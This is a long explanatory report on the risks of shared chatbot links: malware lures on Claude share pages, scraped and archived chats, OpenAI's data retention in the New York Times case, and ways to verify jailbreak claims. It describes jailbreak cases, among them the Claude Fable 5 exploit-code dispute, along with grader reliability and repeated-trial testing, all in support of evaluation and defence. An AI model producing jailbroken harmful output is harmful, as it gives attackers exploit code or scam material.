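Removing a page stops that page, but the attackers have kept finding new ones, first on Evernote and then on Claude again. TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide* covers another fake guide at a Claude share link, which Huntress analysed in August. Huntress doesn't date the infection, so the guide may belong to the spring campaigns.

Bans are only a small setback for the attackers if a new account needs only an email address. Trend Micro doesn't date the bans either, so it isn't clear whether the later chats appeared before or after them. Anthropic's more recent decision to make email invitations the default for shared chats wouldn't have stopped these attackers, because individual users can still choose a public link.

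In February, AdGuard found that the label on artifacts was in small print at the top of the page and didn't appear at all on phones. In July it was a short line in the top left corner that read "Content is user-generated and unverified", according to Notebookcheck's *Fake Claude app*. TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* describes the label as a response to earlier attacks, but AdGuard's account shows that some version existed in February. The label may have put off some visitors, though nobody counted them, but it didn't protect 29 organisations. A warning next to the download button, or one that appears when someone is about to leave claude.ai, would be much harder to overlook.

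Artifacts are limited in what they can load and where they can send data. These limits had blocked Pluto Security's tests, but they did not stop the July attackers, who only needed a link that people would click, which the artifact allowed.

AdGuard partly blames the address, because Anthropic hosts users' pages on claude.ai, its main domain. With a separate domain for users' pages, people who check the address could tell them from Anthropic's own, and security software could treat them with more caution. A separate domain wouldn't stop the attacks, since GitLab and Evernote both keep users' pages at separate addresses and the same kinds of lures appeared there.

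Trend Micro recommends that Anthropic look for shared chats that contain Terminal commands and receive visitors from paid ads. This seems the most promising idea, because it doesn't depend on judging the text alone. When someone clicks on a Google ad, Google adds the ad campaign's number to the address, so Anthropic can tell that the visitor came from an ad. People who share a chat with a friend or a forum almost never pay to advertise it. Anthropic could suspend any advertised chat that contains a command until a person reviews it, and very few ordinary users would notice. Trend Micro reported that Anthropic was adding protections to the sharing feature, but didn't say whether this was one of them.

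## Copies, screenshots and what the company keeps

Suppose the job-seeker remembers a month later that her CV chat is still online. In ChatGPT's settings, under "Data controls", she finds a list of everything she has shared and deletes the link. The link no longer works, but copies of the page may already exist in several other places, few of which OpenAI controls.

| What may survive | Who can remove it | How |
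|---|---|---|
| Her original chat | She can | Delete the conversation itself |
| The copy her friend continued | The friend | Delete it from the friend's account |
| An entry in a search engine | The search engine | A removal request |
| A copy in a web archive | The archive | A request, ideally from OpenAI |
| An entry in a scraped dataset | The maintainer and everyone who downloaded it | A request with the page's exact address |
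| A screenshot | The person who posted it or the site that hosts it | A complaint to either |
| OpenAI's own records | OpenAI | Scheduled deletion after she deletes the chat, with exceptions |

### What each delete button does

Deleting the link leaves the conversation in her account. Deleting the conversation or the account also disables the link, but OpenAI says scheduled tasks, which are instructions that ChatGPT carries out at set times, are an exception. If she has shared such a task, deleting its conversation only pauses the task. The task's own link stays up and shows the full instructions until she deletes that link too. Opting out of model training does not affect any of her links.

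She should copy the address before she deletes the link, because an archive or a dataset's maintainer will need it to find her page. OpenAI's data export for personal accounts lists each shared conversation's title and link identifier, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the export includes deleted links.

### The archived chats of August 2025

Nearly 50,000 shared chats disappeared from Google after OpenAI withdrew its "discoverable" checkbox, according to Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025). Digital Digging and the Belgian researcher Nicolas Deleur then checked the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, and found 110,000 complete ChatGPT conversations that anyone could read. In one, a user in an Arabic-speaking country had asked for a story attacking the president, and the chat contained enough context to trace the user.

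Most links that people only sent privately are missing from the archive, although Digital Digging writes as if pressing Share was enough to put a chat there.

Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, told Digital Digging that nobody had made a large-scale request to exclude ChatGPT's share addresses. If OpenAI asked, he said, "we would probably honor that request". OpenAI didn't respond to Digital Digging. *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (The Irish Times, 11 August 2025) still put the number of accessible chats above 100,000, a figure it took from Digital Digging. The ShareChat collection, built from links in the archive, runs to October 2025, so OpenAI had probably not asked for an exclusion by then.

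Another researcher used the archive mainly as a directory. The method, which julian-b (2025), in *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to*, describes in detail, needed no special access:

1. Ask the archive's public index for every address that begins with "chatgpt.com/share", and do the same for Grok, Claude, Copilot, Mistral and Qwen.
2. Work out how each company's share page loads the text of the conversation.
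3. Have a program request every chat on the list, if necessary getting past the check that is meant to stop such programs.

The collection produced 143,142 links with readable conversations. The text seems to have come from the companies' own servers, so deleting a link beforehand would have kept the conversation out of this collection but would not have removed the archive's saved copy. A quick search found access keys for online services, and the Claude chats included their creators' full names.

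404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* also covers chats on the Internet Archive. Cox (2025), in *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, reports that a researcher scraped another set of almost 100,000 chats from Google's results while they were still listed, about 20 times as many as Fast Company had found. These chats ranged from requests for LinkedIn posts to what appeared to be the text of non-disclosure agreements. The collections probably overlap, so adding their totals would count many chats more than once.

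*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) gives the best description of what such a collection contains. In August 2025 the researchers gathered 102,627 shared chats from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, using web archives and search engines to find the links. They then used a language model running on their own computer to look for private data in what users had written. It found some in 8,131 of the 100,342 chats it could analyse, or 8%. The model's accuracy was 77.5% against expert judgments, so the 8% is rough. Most of the problems were minor, but 247 were critical, such as a working password or a health record with a name attached.

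In long conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the chat. Someone who checks only the top of the preview before sharing would miss most of them.

The links that Mollaeefar and colleagues used no longer work, which they attribute to the companies changing their sharing features or removing old pages. For a while, the researchers had copies of chats that had disappeared from the companies' sites, but they planned to delete them after the study. The person who compiled the collection of 143,142 links wrote instead about being able to search it "at any time" for companies whose employees had accidentally revealed something.

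An archived page can also contain information that readers don't see. Read Write Newsletter's *The curious case of ChatGPT share* describes finding a field for an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, in the code of archived ChatGPT pages. The number changed when a colleague opened a test link from two connections, so it seems to belong to the visitor rather than the person who wrote the chat. If the job-seeker's friend saved the page's code and passed it on, he might give away his own IP address.

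### Scraped chats as research and training data

Some collections are now maintained as products. *sharetrawl* (2026), a dataset for safety research, held 244,484 conversations from nine chatbots in September 2026 and grows every week. Its software searches web archives, security-scanning services, code repositories, forums and social networks for share links. The maintainers approve each user of the dataset by hand and forbid attempts to identify anyone.

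People who find themselves in the dataset can ask for removal by posting the share link in a discussion on its page. The maintainers then remove the conversation at the next weekly update and delete all earlier versions of the dataset. Users of the data have agreed to delete anything the maintainers tell them has been removed. This procedure is better than what most scraped data comes with, but it has gaps. The job-seeker would have to know that the dataset exists and that she is in it. Her request might also show the link to other people, and nobody can check whether those who have already downloaded the files delete her conversation.

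Moderators also can't remove copies of a harmful page by disabling the original. *sharetrawl* keeps toxic answers because other datasets often remove them and researchers need them to test their detectors. It excludes child-safety material but includes 1,173 conversations that a model labelled as jailbreaks. Even if OpenAI disabled every ChatGPT page among them, approved researchers would still have the text.

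Training on shared chats started with ShareGPT, the browser extension from December 2022. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) examined a dataset of 50,496 conversations that people had shared through it by March 2023. Academic and open-source developers widely used this dataset for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected examples. Someone who only wanted to send a colleague a link had therefore helped train other people's chatbots. Zhang and colleagues thought users of the extension might not have expected the public to see their chats.

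The researchers' software detected possible personal information in about 30,000 of the conversations. Because such software also flags harmless names, they read 200 conversations themselves, favoring those with a lot of personal details. They found that users had exposed other people's information as well as their own.

If the job-seeker's chat had been in that dataset, removing it now wouldn't change a model already trained on it. Language models memorise some of their training data and can repeat it in response to the right prompt. Researchers have proposed ways to erase particular facts from a trained model, but each developer would have to apply them, and she couldn't know which developers to ask.

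Zhang and colleagues also interviewed 19 chatbot users about what they thought happened to their data. Several had mistaken ideas about how ChatGPT produced its answers or learned from conversations, and most didn't know they could opt out of having their chats used for training. Almost all took some precautions anyway. The sample was small and the interviews weren't mainly about share links, but someone who doesn't realise that OpenAI may train on her chats is unlikely to guess that strangers may train on the ones she shares. Researchers are still using shared chats too. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) draws on ShareChat to study when users question a chatbot's answers.

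### How long OpenAI keeps a deleted chat

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) sets out the company's normal deletion periods.

| Product | Who controls how long chats stay | What happens after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | The user | Gone from the account at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Team (now Business) | Each user | Gone from OpenAI's systems within 30 days |
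| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The workspace's administrators | Gone from OpenAI's systems within 30 days |
| API, for software developers | The developer, for some data | OpenAI's logs expire after 30 days in any case |
| API with Zero Data Retention | Does not apply | OpenAI never stores the text |

The job-seeker's 30 days begin when she deletes the chat. Deleting only the link doesn't start the 30 days, because the conversation stays in her account. If she never deletes it, OpenAI can keep it indefinitely. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI holds tens of billions of ChatGPT logs in the ordinary course of business.

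OpenAI also makes an exception for chats that it must keep for "legal or security reasons". This could cover a conversation that led to a ban or a police request, and the exception has no maximum period. A user who deletes a chat flagged as a violation therefore can't assume that it will be gone in 30 days.

### When a court stopped the deletions

The legal exception turned out to be very large. On 27 December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying its articles to train their models, and other news organisations later joined the case. The news organisations wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for users. People who had used it to get around a paywall might have been especially likely to delete those chats, so a sample without deleted chats could have been misleading.

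On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all the output logs it would otherwise delete. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, point out that these included chats users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws required it to erase. The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most API customers. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, says it also covered temporary chats. Enterprise, Edu and Zero Data Retention customers were exempt.

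OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, but she refused within days because she thought it was too early to weigh the burden against the benefit. OpenAI then took its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein. He rejected them and suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allowed the company to keep data for legal proceedings, according to Ars Technica's *NYT To Start Searching Deleted ChatGPT Logs After Beating OpenAI In Court*.

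On 9 October 2025, Wang approved an agreement between the two sides to end the order. Under it, OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data had ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), it must also keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts the parties had agreed on.

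An American who deleted a chat on 1 June 2025 would normally have expected it to be gone by July. In its 22 October update, OpenAI said it was still storing data from April to September in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The April data predates the order and may consist of chats that were still within their 30 days when the order arrived. Someone in Germany who deleted a chat on 1 June was much better off once the agreement took effect.

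### Twenty million chats for the newspapers' lawyers

The court dealt separately with keeping chats and handing them over. The plaintiffs originally wanted 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million and said that anonymising them would take about 12 weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI later resisted producing the full sample and proposed to search it and hand over only relevant conversations.

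The 20 million chats were a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). OpenAI said the data it had set aside between April and September 2025 would not go to the Times, so reports that the newspaper's lawyers would read everyone's deleted chats were misleading.

OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant to the case. If so, only about 2,000 of the 20 million conversations were relevant, and the company would be exposing the rest without helping the case. The plaintiffs' best answer is that they couldn't measure how often copying happened without also seeing the conversations in which it didn't. They also had little reason to let OpenAI decide which chats were relevant.

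Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 7 November 2025 and refused to reconsider on 2 December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* explains that he thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing confidentiality order protected users well enough. The plaintiffs' side can search the logs but can't copy or print anything that isn't directly relevant, according to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that Anthropic was willing to produce five million chats in another case.

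On 9 July 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting or compressing billions of conversations, in some cases after the preservation order. They also accused it of replacing millions of the logs they had requested and of blacking out so much of the sample that it was "unusable". *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million anonymised chats when it told the court that such data was hard to search.

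These are one side's accusations, and *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) includes no immediate response from the company. The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. OpenAI's timeline of the lawsuit, which runs to 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on the motion, though OpenAI chooses what to include.

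The complaint about redaction would matter even if OpenAI had acted in good faith. Removing names and addresses protects the people in the logs, but newspaper articles also contain many names and places. Software that removes these makes it harder to tell whether ChatGPT copied an article.

### Screenshots on someone else's site

A court can give OpenAI orders about its chat logs, but OpenAI has no such authority over screenshots posted on Reddit. If a screenshot of an embarrassing ChatGPT answer spreads there, the company has a few options, none very strong.

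OpenAI can report the post under the site's rules. This may work if the picture shows someone's phone number or instructions for a weapon. It probably won't if the answer is merely wrong or offensive, because most sites allow people to criticise a company's product. The job-seeker would have a better chance than the company of getting a picture of her CV removed, because the post invades her privacy.

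Hosts have established procedures for copyright claims, but US copyright requires human authorship, so an answer that the model wrote by itself may not be protected. The job-seeker may own the rights to the CV she pasted in, which would again give her a better claim than the company. Even a valid claim can fail if the poster used the text for criticism or news reporting. OpenAI would also find it awkward to bring such a claim, because it defends its own use of newspaper articles as fair use.

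Graham called OpenAI the "rights holder" for material on chatgpt.com, but that doesn't settle who owns the text. The Internet Archive can respect a website's wishes without deciding that question, but a site that hosts a critical screenshot has much less reason to respect them.

Trademark law mainly prevents people from being confused about who made or endorsed something. A ChatGPT logo in a genuine screenshot correctly identifies the source of the answer. OpenAI would have a much stronger case against a copied download page like the one in the malware campaign, because the logo there leads people to believe the page is OpenAI's.

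The company can also reply in public, for example to say that it has fixed the problem. It needs nobody's permission and can reply within the hour. However, many people who saw the screenshot will never see the reply, and others will see the screenshot only because of the reply. If the poster has cropped out the prompt, the company can't publish the rest of the chat without exposing a user's private conversation. It may not be able to find the chat, because a screenshot needn't show an address or an account. The screenshot may also be forged, and proving that takes different evidence.

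Finding every copy is hard too. A site can use hash matching to block exact duplicates of a picture, but exact matching won't catch a cropped version or retyped text.

### Delete it or keep it

The case for deleting chats quickly is that stored conversations can do harm years later. A thief might steal them, a court might order the company to hand them over, or an employee might read them. OpenAI describes itself as one of the most targeted organisations in the world, which is a good reason for it to keep fewer chats. Users have also made decisions based on the 30-day limit they were promised.

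One reason to keep some deleted pages is that the person who wants a page gone isn't always the person it harmed. A scammer can publish a fake invoice, collect the money and delete both the link and the chat that afternoon. If the victim complains to OpenAI two months later, the company's copy may be the best evidence left, but under its normal rules OpenAI would already have deleted that copy. Appeals create a similar problem because the EU's right to complain about a moderation decision, where it applies, lasts at least six months, much longer than the 30-day deletion period.

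A company could reasonably keep a separate copy of any page it removes, or that someone credibly reports, until the appeal period ends. It should tell the user and let very few employees open the copy. OpenAI's locked store for the Times case shows that it can separate data this way. But keeping everything a detector flags would go too far. In the earlier example with a million shared pages, the company would have to store 19,900 acceptable pages to preserve 4,500 bad ones. If it waited for a reviewer to confirm each violation, it would keep far fewer innocent people's conversations.

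If OpenAI asked the Internet Archive to exclude every ChatGPT share link, it would protect people who had shared a CV or a medical question without thinking, but journalists and researchers would lose public evidence of what the model wrote, including answers OpenAI might prefer people to forget. Excluding a page only when its creator deletes the link would be fairer, but OpenAI would have to tell the archive about each deletion, and the archive would have to act on it.

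Encryption could take part of this decision away from the company. In November 2025, OpenAI said it was developing client-side encryption, which would lock messages on the user's device so that even OpenAI couldn't read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious ones might reach human reviewers. Anyone with the link would still need to be able to read a shared page, so OpenAI could copy it when someone reported it. But if the user had shared only one answer, the rest of the conversation might stay locked, even when a reviewer needed it to judge an appeal.

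## Checking a jailbreak claim from a link or a screenshot

Suppose a security researcher blogs that she jailbroke ChatGPT and links to a conversation in which it writes a program that steals passwords. OpenAI then disables the linked page, leaving her post with a dead link and a screenshot. She is claiming that ChatGPT produced this text, that the text is harmful, and that ChatGPT does this reliably enough to matter. Any of these can be false while the others are true. She could have forged the screenshot even though the flaw exists. The answer could be genuine but contain a program that crashes on its first line. Or the program could work but be the only success in a thousand tries.

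| Evidence | The model produced the text | The text is harmful | The model does it reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Weak evidence, because forging one is easy | Readers can judge only what is in the picture | No evidence |
| Working share link | Strong evidence, though hidden settings may have shaped the answer | Readers can judge everything on the page | Shows one success but not the failures |
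| Dead share link | Almost no evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Repeated tests | Show that the model can produce similar text | Testers can judge each new answer | Good evidence after enough tries |
| The company's logs | Strong evidence, but outsiders have to trust the company | The company can judge the whole chat | Could show failures as well as successes |

### Forging a screenshot

The easiest way to forge a screenshot is to change the text of the web page in a browser, which requires no image editing. A browser draws a page from a copy of its code on the user's computer, and the browser's developer tools let the user change that copy. Know Your Meme explains that pressing F12 opens these tools in Chrome, Edge and Firefox. Someone can ask ChatGPT a harmless question, replace the answer with a threat and take a screenshot. The fonts, spacing and logo will be right because the browser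 drew them. The edit doesn't change OpenAI's copy of the chat, so the fake answer disappears from the page when it reloads.

MakeUseOf compares a real ChatGPT screenshot with a fake one and advises readers to look for visual flaws. That can catch clumsy image editing but not a screenshot of a page that somebody altered in the browser. Image generators have also made forgery easier. Jordan News' *Investigation Flags ChatGPT on Fake News* describes tests in which ChatGPT and Gemini both produced fake news screenshots, and ChatGPT's were apparently more convincing. Microsoft's Copilot made similar material but often labelled it as AI-generated.

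It is better to look for the original than to study the screenshot. For a suspicious tweet, GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, recommends searching the site and then the web archives, in case the author has deleted the tweet. This works less well for chats, because a screenshot often shows no address and the archives mostly lack links that people only sent privately. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the screenshot is fake.

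The next step is to ask the person who posted the screenshot for a share link. A refusal is a reason for doubt but not proof of forgery, since the rest of the chat may be private or the company may have blocked sharing.

### What a share link leaves out

A share link is much harder to fake than a screenshot because the page comes from the company's server. The author can still change how the page looks on her own screen, but everyone else who opens the link sees the stored version.

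Before relying on a link, readers should check its domain and whether the page is really a conversation. A forger can build a lookalike page on another domain, and OpenAI tells people to confirm that a link uses chatgpt.com. Someone could presumably also imitate a chat with the method behind Pluto Security's swapped artifact or the fake outage notice on chatgpt.com.

Even a genuine conversation page doesn't contain everything that influenced the answer. The table combines the help pages of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DuckDuckGo.

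| Product | What readers see | What they may not see |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The conversation or a single answer, and sometimes images and uploaded files | Custom instructions and the sources of remembered information |
| Claude | The messages up to the snapshot, including artifacts | Files the user attached |
| Gemini | One prompt and its answer, or the whole chat, with uploaded images and the name of any Gem | The Gem's instructions, unless the user includes them |
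| Duck.ai | One answer or the whole chat, with files the chatbot generated | Files the user uploaded |

Custom instructions are directions that ChatGPT applies to all of a user's chats. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, people who open a shared link can't see them. If a user had told ChatGPT to answer everything as a foul-mouthed pirate, the shared page would show a polite question and a stream of insults, with no sign that the user had asked for them. Memory can have a similar effect, because ChatGPT may draw on past chats or saved facts, and OpenAI leaves the list of these sources off the shared page.

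For Claude, an attached file can have the same effect. People outside the user's organisation who are invited to a chat by email don't see attached files either, and Anthropic also withholds the raw data Claude received from connected services. If Claude quotes something alarming from a document, a reader may think Claude made it up.

The title of a shared conversation isn't reliable evidence either. OpenAI's *How to Update a Shared Link* explains that the user who shared it can change the title, so a heading such as "ChatGPT admits it wants revenge" may be the user's own words.

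Links to a single answer need the most caution. Moonlock got Claude to repeat a scammer's instructions word for word. If someone did the same with ChatGPT and shared only the answer, the page would correctly show that ChatGPT produced the text, even though the user wrote it. A link to the whole conversation would normally reveal this.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't say on their help pages for public links whether readers can see the exact model version or earlier drafts of an edited message. ChatGPT users can rewrite a message and get a new answer, so a page with one question and one answer could be the result of forty attempts. If the page doesn't show the model version, anyone who wants to repeat the test may not know which model to use.

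### What a dead link proves

When a company disables a shared conversation's page, outsiders lose the best public evidence that the model produced the text. People with a screenshot can no longer compare it with the original, and new readers can't tell whether an original existed.

A dead link also doesn't show who removed the page. On Gemini, anyone who opens a deleted link gets a message that the chat no longer exists, and Google sends them to the home page. The author may have deleted the chat, or the link may have expired. Google's help page doesn't describe a different message for chats that Google took down.

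When a shared chat disappears, the person who posted it may claim that the company is hiding the truth, and a critic may claim that the poster deleted a fake. Neither has evidence. Companies could largely settle such disputes by leaving a short notice at the address, showing when the page was removed and whether the user or the company removed it. The notice wouldn't have to describe what was on the page.

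Users have reported both blocked and broken links. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *I can't create a shareable link for my custom GPT conversation anymore*, one user said they lost the option to share after a content warning appeared during a chat that was only about screenwriting structure. Another had the same problem without a warning, and a third said their chat was about tenth-grade world history. The first report is plausible because OpenAI says it may block sharing. But these are users' own accounts, and a technical fault would have looked the same to them.

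One person in the thread pointed out that if ChatGPT flags a harmless chat and blocks the link, the user can't show anyone the mistake. The forum users could only describe their chats from memory, and readers had to take their word for it.

A second thread, *Is the ChatGPT "Shared Links" manager broken for you too?*, reports that links in the settings menu opened an empty chat or a login page. The cause seemed to be a few stray characters in the address, and the original links still worked. Anyone who didn't notice the characters could easily have concluded that OpenAI had taken the chats down. The thread also asks OpenAI to tell people when moderators have "scanned and de-listed" their chats, but gives no example of this happening.

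### Answers that only look harmful

A model that doesn't refuse a request hasn't necessarily helped with it. Early jailbreak studies often counted an answer as a success if it lacked a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed that the grading methods then in use greatly overstated success compared with human judgment. Many jailbreaks produced answers with little useful content, and the jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training tended to make the model less capable.

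Their grader, StrongREJECT, first checks whether the model refused. It then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. With r = 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s for specificity and c for convincingness, the score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

A refusal always scores 0. A confident but completely vague answer, with c = 5 and s = 1, scores 0.5. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) counted only scores above 0.5 as successes in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, so this answer would not count as a success.

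The choice of grader can also greatly change the measured success rate. For one type of attack on three small models, a check for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases as successes, while a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions counted 4. The researchers then read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only repeated the request. A screenshot of such an answer could still look alarming because it would contain the harmful request and no refusal.

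A convincing answer can still be wrong. Hardly anyone can safely test instructions for a weapon, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used harmless questions with known answers, for example in mathematics. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, they trained models to refuse these questions and then jailbroke them. Every jailbreak they tried got the models to do mathematics again, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

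Many jailbroken answers were nonsense in 2024, but that is a weaker reason to dismiss one from a leading model in late 2026. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the weakest Claude model they tested lost 33.1% of its performance on average when jailbroken, while the strongest lost only 7.7%.

Researchers usually use software to grade whether a jailbreak succeeded, and its quality varies widely. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of these graders with human judgments. In one set of 330 answers, none was a refusal, but people had labelled only 73 (22%) as successful jailbreaks. The best grader wrongly counted 3.9% of the failures as successes. About a third of the answers that the JailbreakBench grader counted as successes were failures.

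In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four graders on 596 answers. Gao's figures imply that people had judged about 270 of them harmful. A classifier built for this job flagged about 315. Three small general-purpose chat models, which Gao asked only for a verdict, flagged about 216, 50 and 18. Depending on the grader, a researcher could report a jailbreak success rate of 53% or 3% for the same answers.

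Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision. For the classifier, 315 × 0.835 gives about 263, close to the human count of 270. The correction doesn't help when a grader misses most harmful answers. It would lower the 18 flags to 16, even further from the human count.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) is the most critical of automated graders. Using 6,642 human labels, it found that graders were, on average, only slightly better than a coin toss. But people labelled only answers that another automated grader had flagged as harmful, so the easy refusals were missing. This probably explains much of the gap between these results and Mu's. The labellers also judged whether the model was willing to help, not whether its help would work, so a password stealer that crashed could still count as harmful.

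The practical way to test the researcher's program is to have someone run it on an isolated computer. A reader of her blog can't do that from a screenshot of only the first twenty lines.

### How many tries a fair test needs

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), judging prompts from a single try misclassifies 7.6% of them. In that study, turning down the randomness made this switching less common but didn't eliminate it.

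If an input succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a success rate of 5%, the probability of 59 failures in a row is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, so 59 tries give slightly more than a 95% chance of at least one success.

| True success rate | Tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
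| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a sceptic tries the researcher's input 59 times and it never works, its success rate is probably below 5%, but this doesn't show that the researcher lied. After only ten failures, the rate is probably below about 26%. As a rule of thumb, after n failures and no successes, the rate is probably below 3 ÷ n.

A few successes don't give a precise estimate of the rate either. Three successes in 60 tries is an observed rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

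The formula assumes that the tries are independent. Each one should start in a new chat, without custom instructions or memory, because an earlier refusal may influence the next answer. Repeating the question 59 times in one conversation is closer to one long test than to 59 independent ones.

A share link shows that an input worked, but not how many times people tried it. If 100,000 people try an input that works once in 10,000 attempts, about ten will succeed, and those ten are the most likely to post links. All ten pages would be genuine, but another reader who tried the input would almost certainly fail.

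Rare failures matter because an attacker can keep trying. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old model that anyone can download. None of the answers counted as a successful attack when they made each request once. When they repeated each request 100 times in the same words, the StrongREJECT-style grader found at least one success for 25 of the 50.

That number may be too high, because a grader that checks 100 answers has 100 chances to make a mistake. Even if it wrongly passed only 1% of failed answers, it would have a 63% chance of reporting at least one success among 100 failures. A person should therefore read the answers the grader passed.

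Reproducing the jailbreak makes a screenshot more believable but doesn't prove it is genuine. The new answer will be worded differently, and someone could forge a screenshot of an answer that the model would readily have given.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users because it couldn't reliably check their nationality.

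The public had almost nothing to examine. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government gave the company no details of the threat when it demanded that the models be withdrawn. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given it only verbal evidence, though the company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the decision.

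Anthropic agreed that the model had produced the output but disputed how harmful it was. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow and not a full jailbreak. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls.

Anthropic then tested whether the output gave an attacker anything new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Comparing models this way is a good way to judge harm, because an answer that any free chatbot would give adds little danger. But Anthropic was testing its own product while the government was keeping it off the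 market, and outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison without the transcript.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, so the decision doesn't show which side was right about the original flaw.

An update such as the new filter can also spoil a later test. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The original report was true, but even if the technique had worked every time before the update, an outsider who tried it 59 times in July, at a remaining success rate of 1%, would have had only about a 45% chance of seeing it work at least once.

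A later test could also seem to succeed even though the filter blocked the request. When that happens, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, which was one of the eight models that could produce the same demonstration. A tester who missed the notice might think that Fable 5 had written Opus 4.8's answer.

OpenAI also updates and retires models, and it automatically moves custom GPTs off retired ones, so the chatbot behind an old link may now run on a different model. Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their study partly because companies change them without notice. They also found that companies often suspended accounts that submitted harmful questions, which could stop a tester long before the fifty-ninth try.

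The argument was partly about what "jailbreak" means. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* covers another claim about the same model, which outsiders couldn't settle because neither side disclosed enough. The article suggests that companies typically reserve "jailbreak" for a complete and reliable bypass, while researchers use it for any method that gets restricted output. That doesn't quite fit Anthropic's later post, in which the company defines jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards and says it expects many minor ones.

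Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale to replace the yes-or-no question. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others can find the technique. An input that needs hundreds of tries would score lower for ease than one that works immediately, so reliability would affect the severity rating.

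### Whether to publish the whole transcript

Public transcripts let outsiders check a company's claims about its own model. Fortune's reporters read Grok's drug recipe on xAI's own site, so xAI couldn't easily have dismissed it as a forgery. In the Fable 5 dispute, by contrast, readers had to choose between two accounts of a report they couldn't see. Private channels don't always work either. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher complained in December 2026 that Anthropic hadn't answered his reports of a jailbreak that he said still worked.

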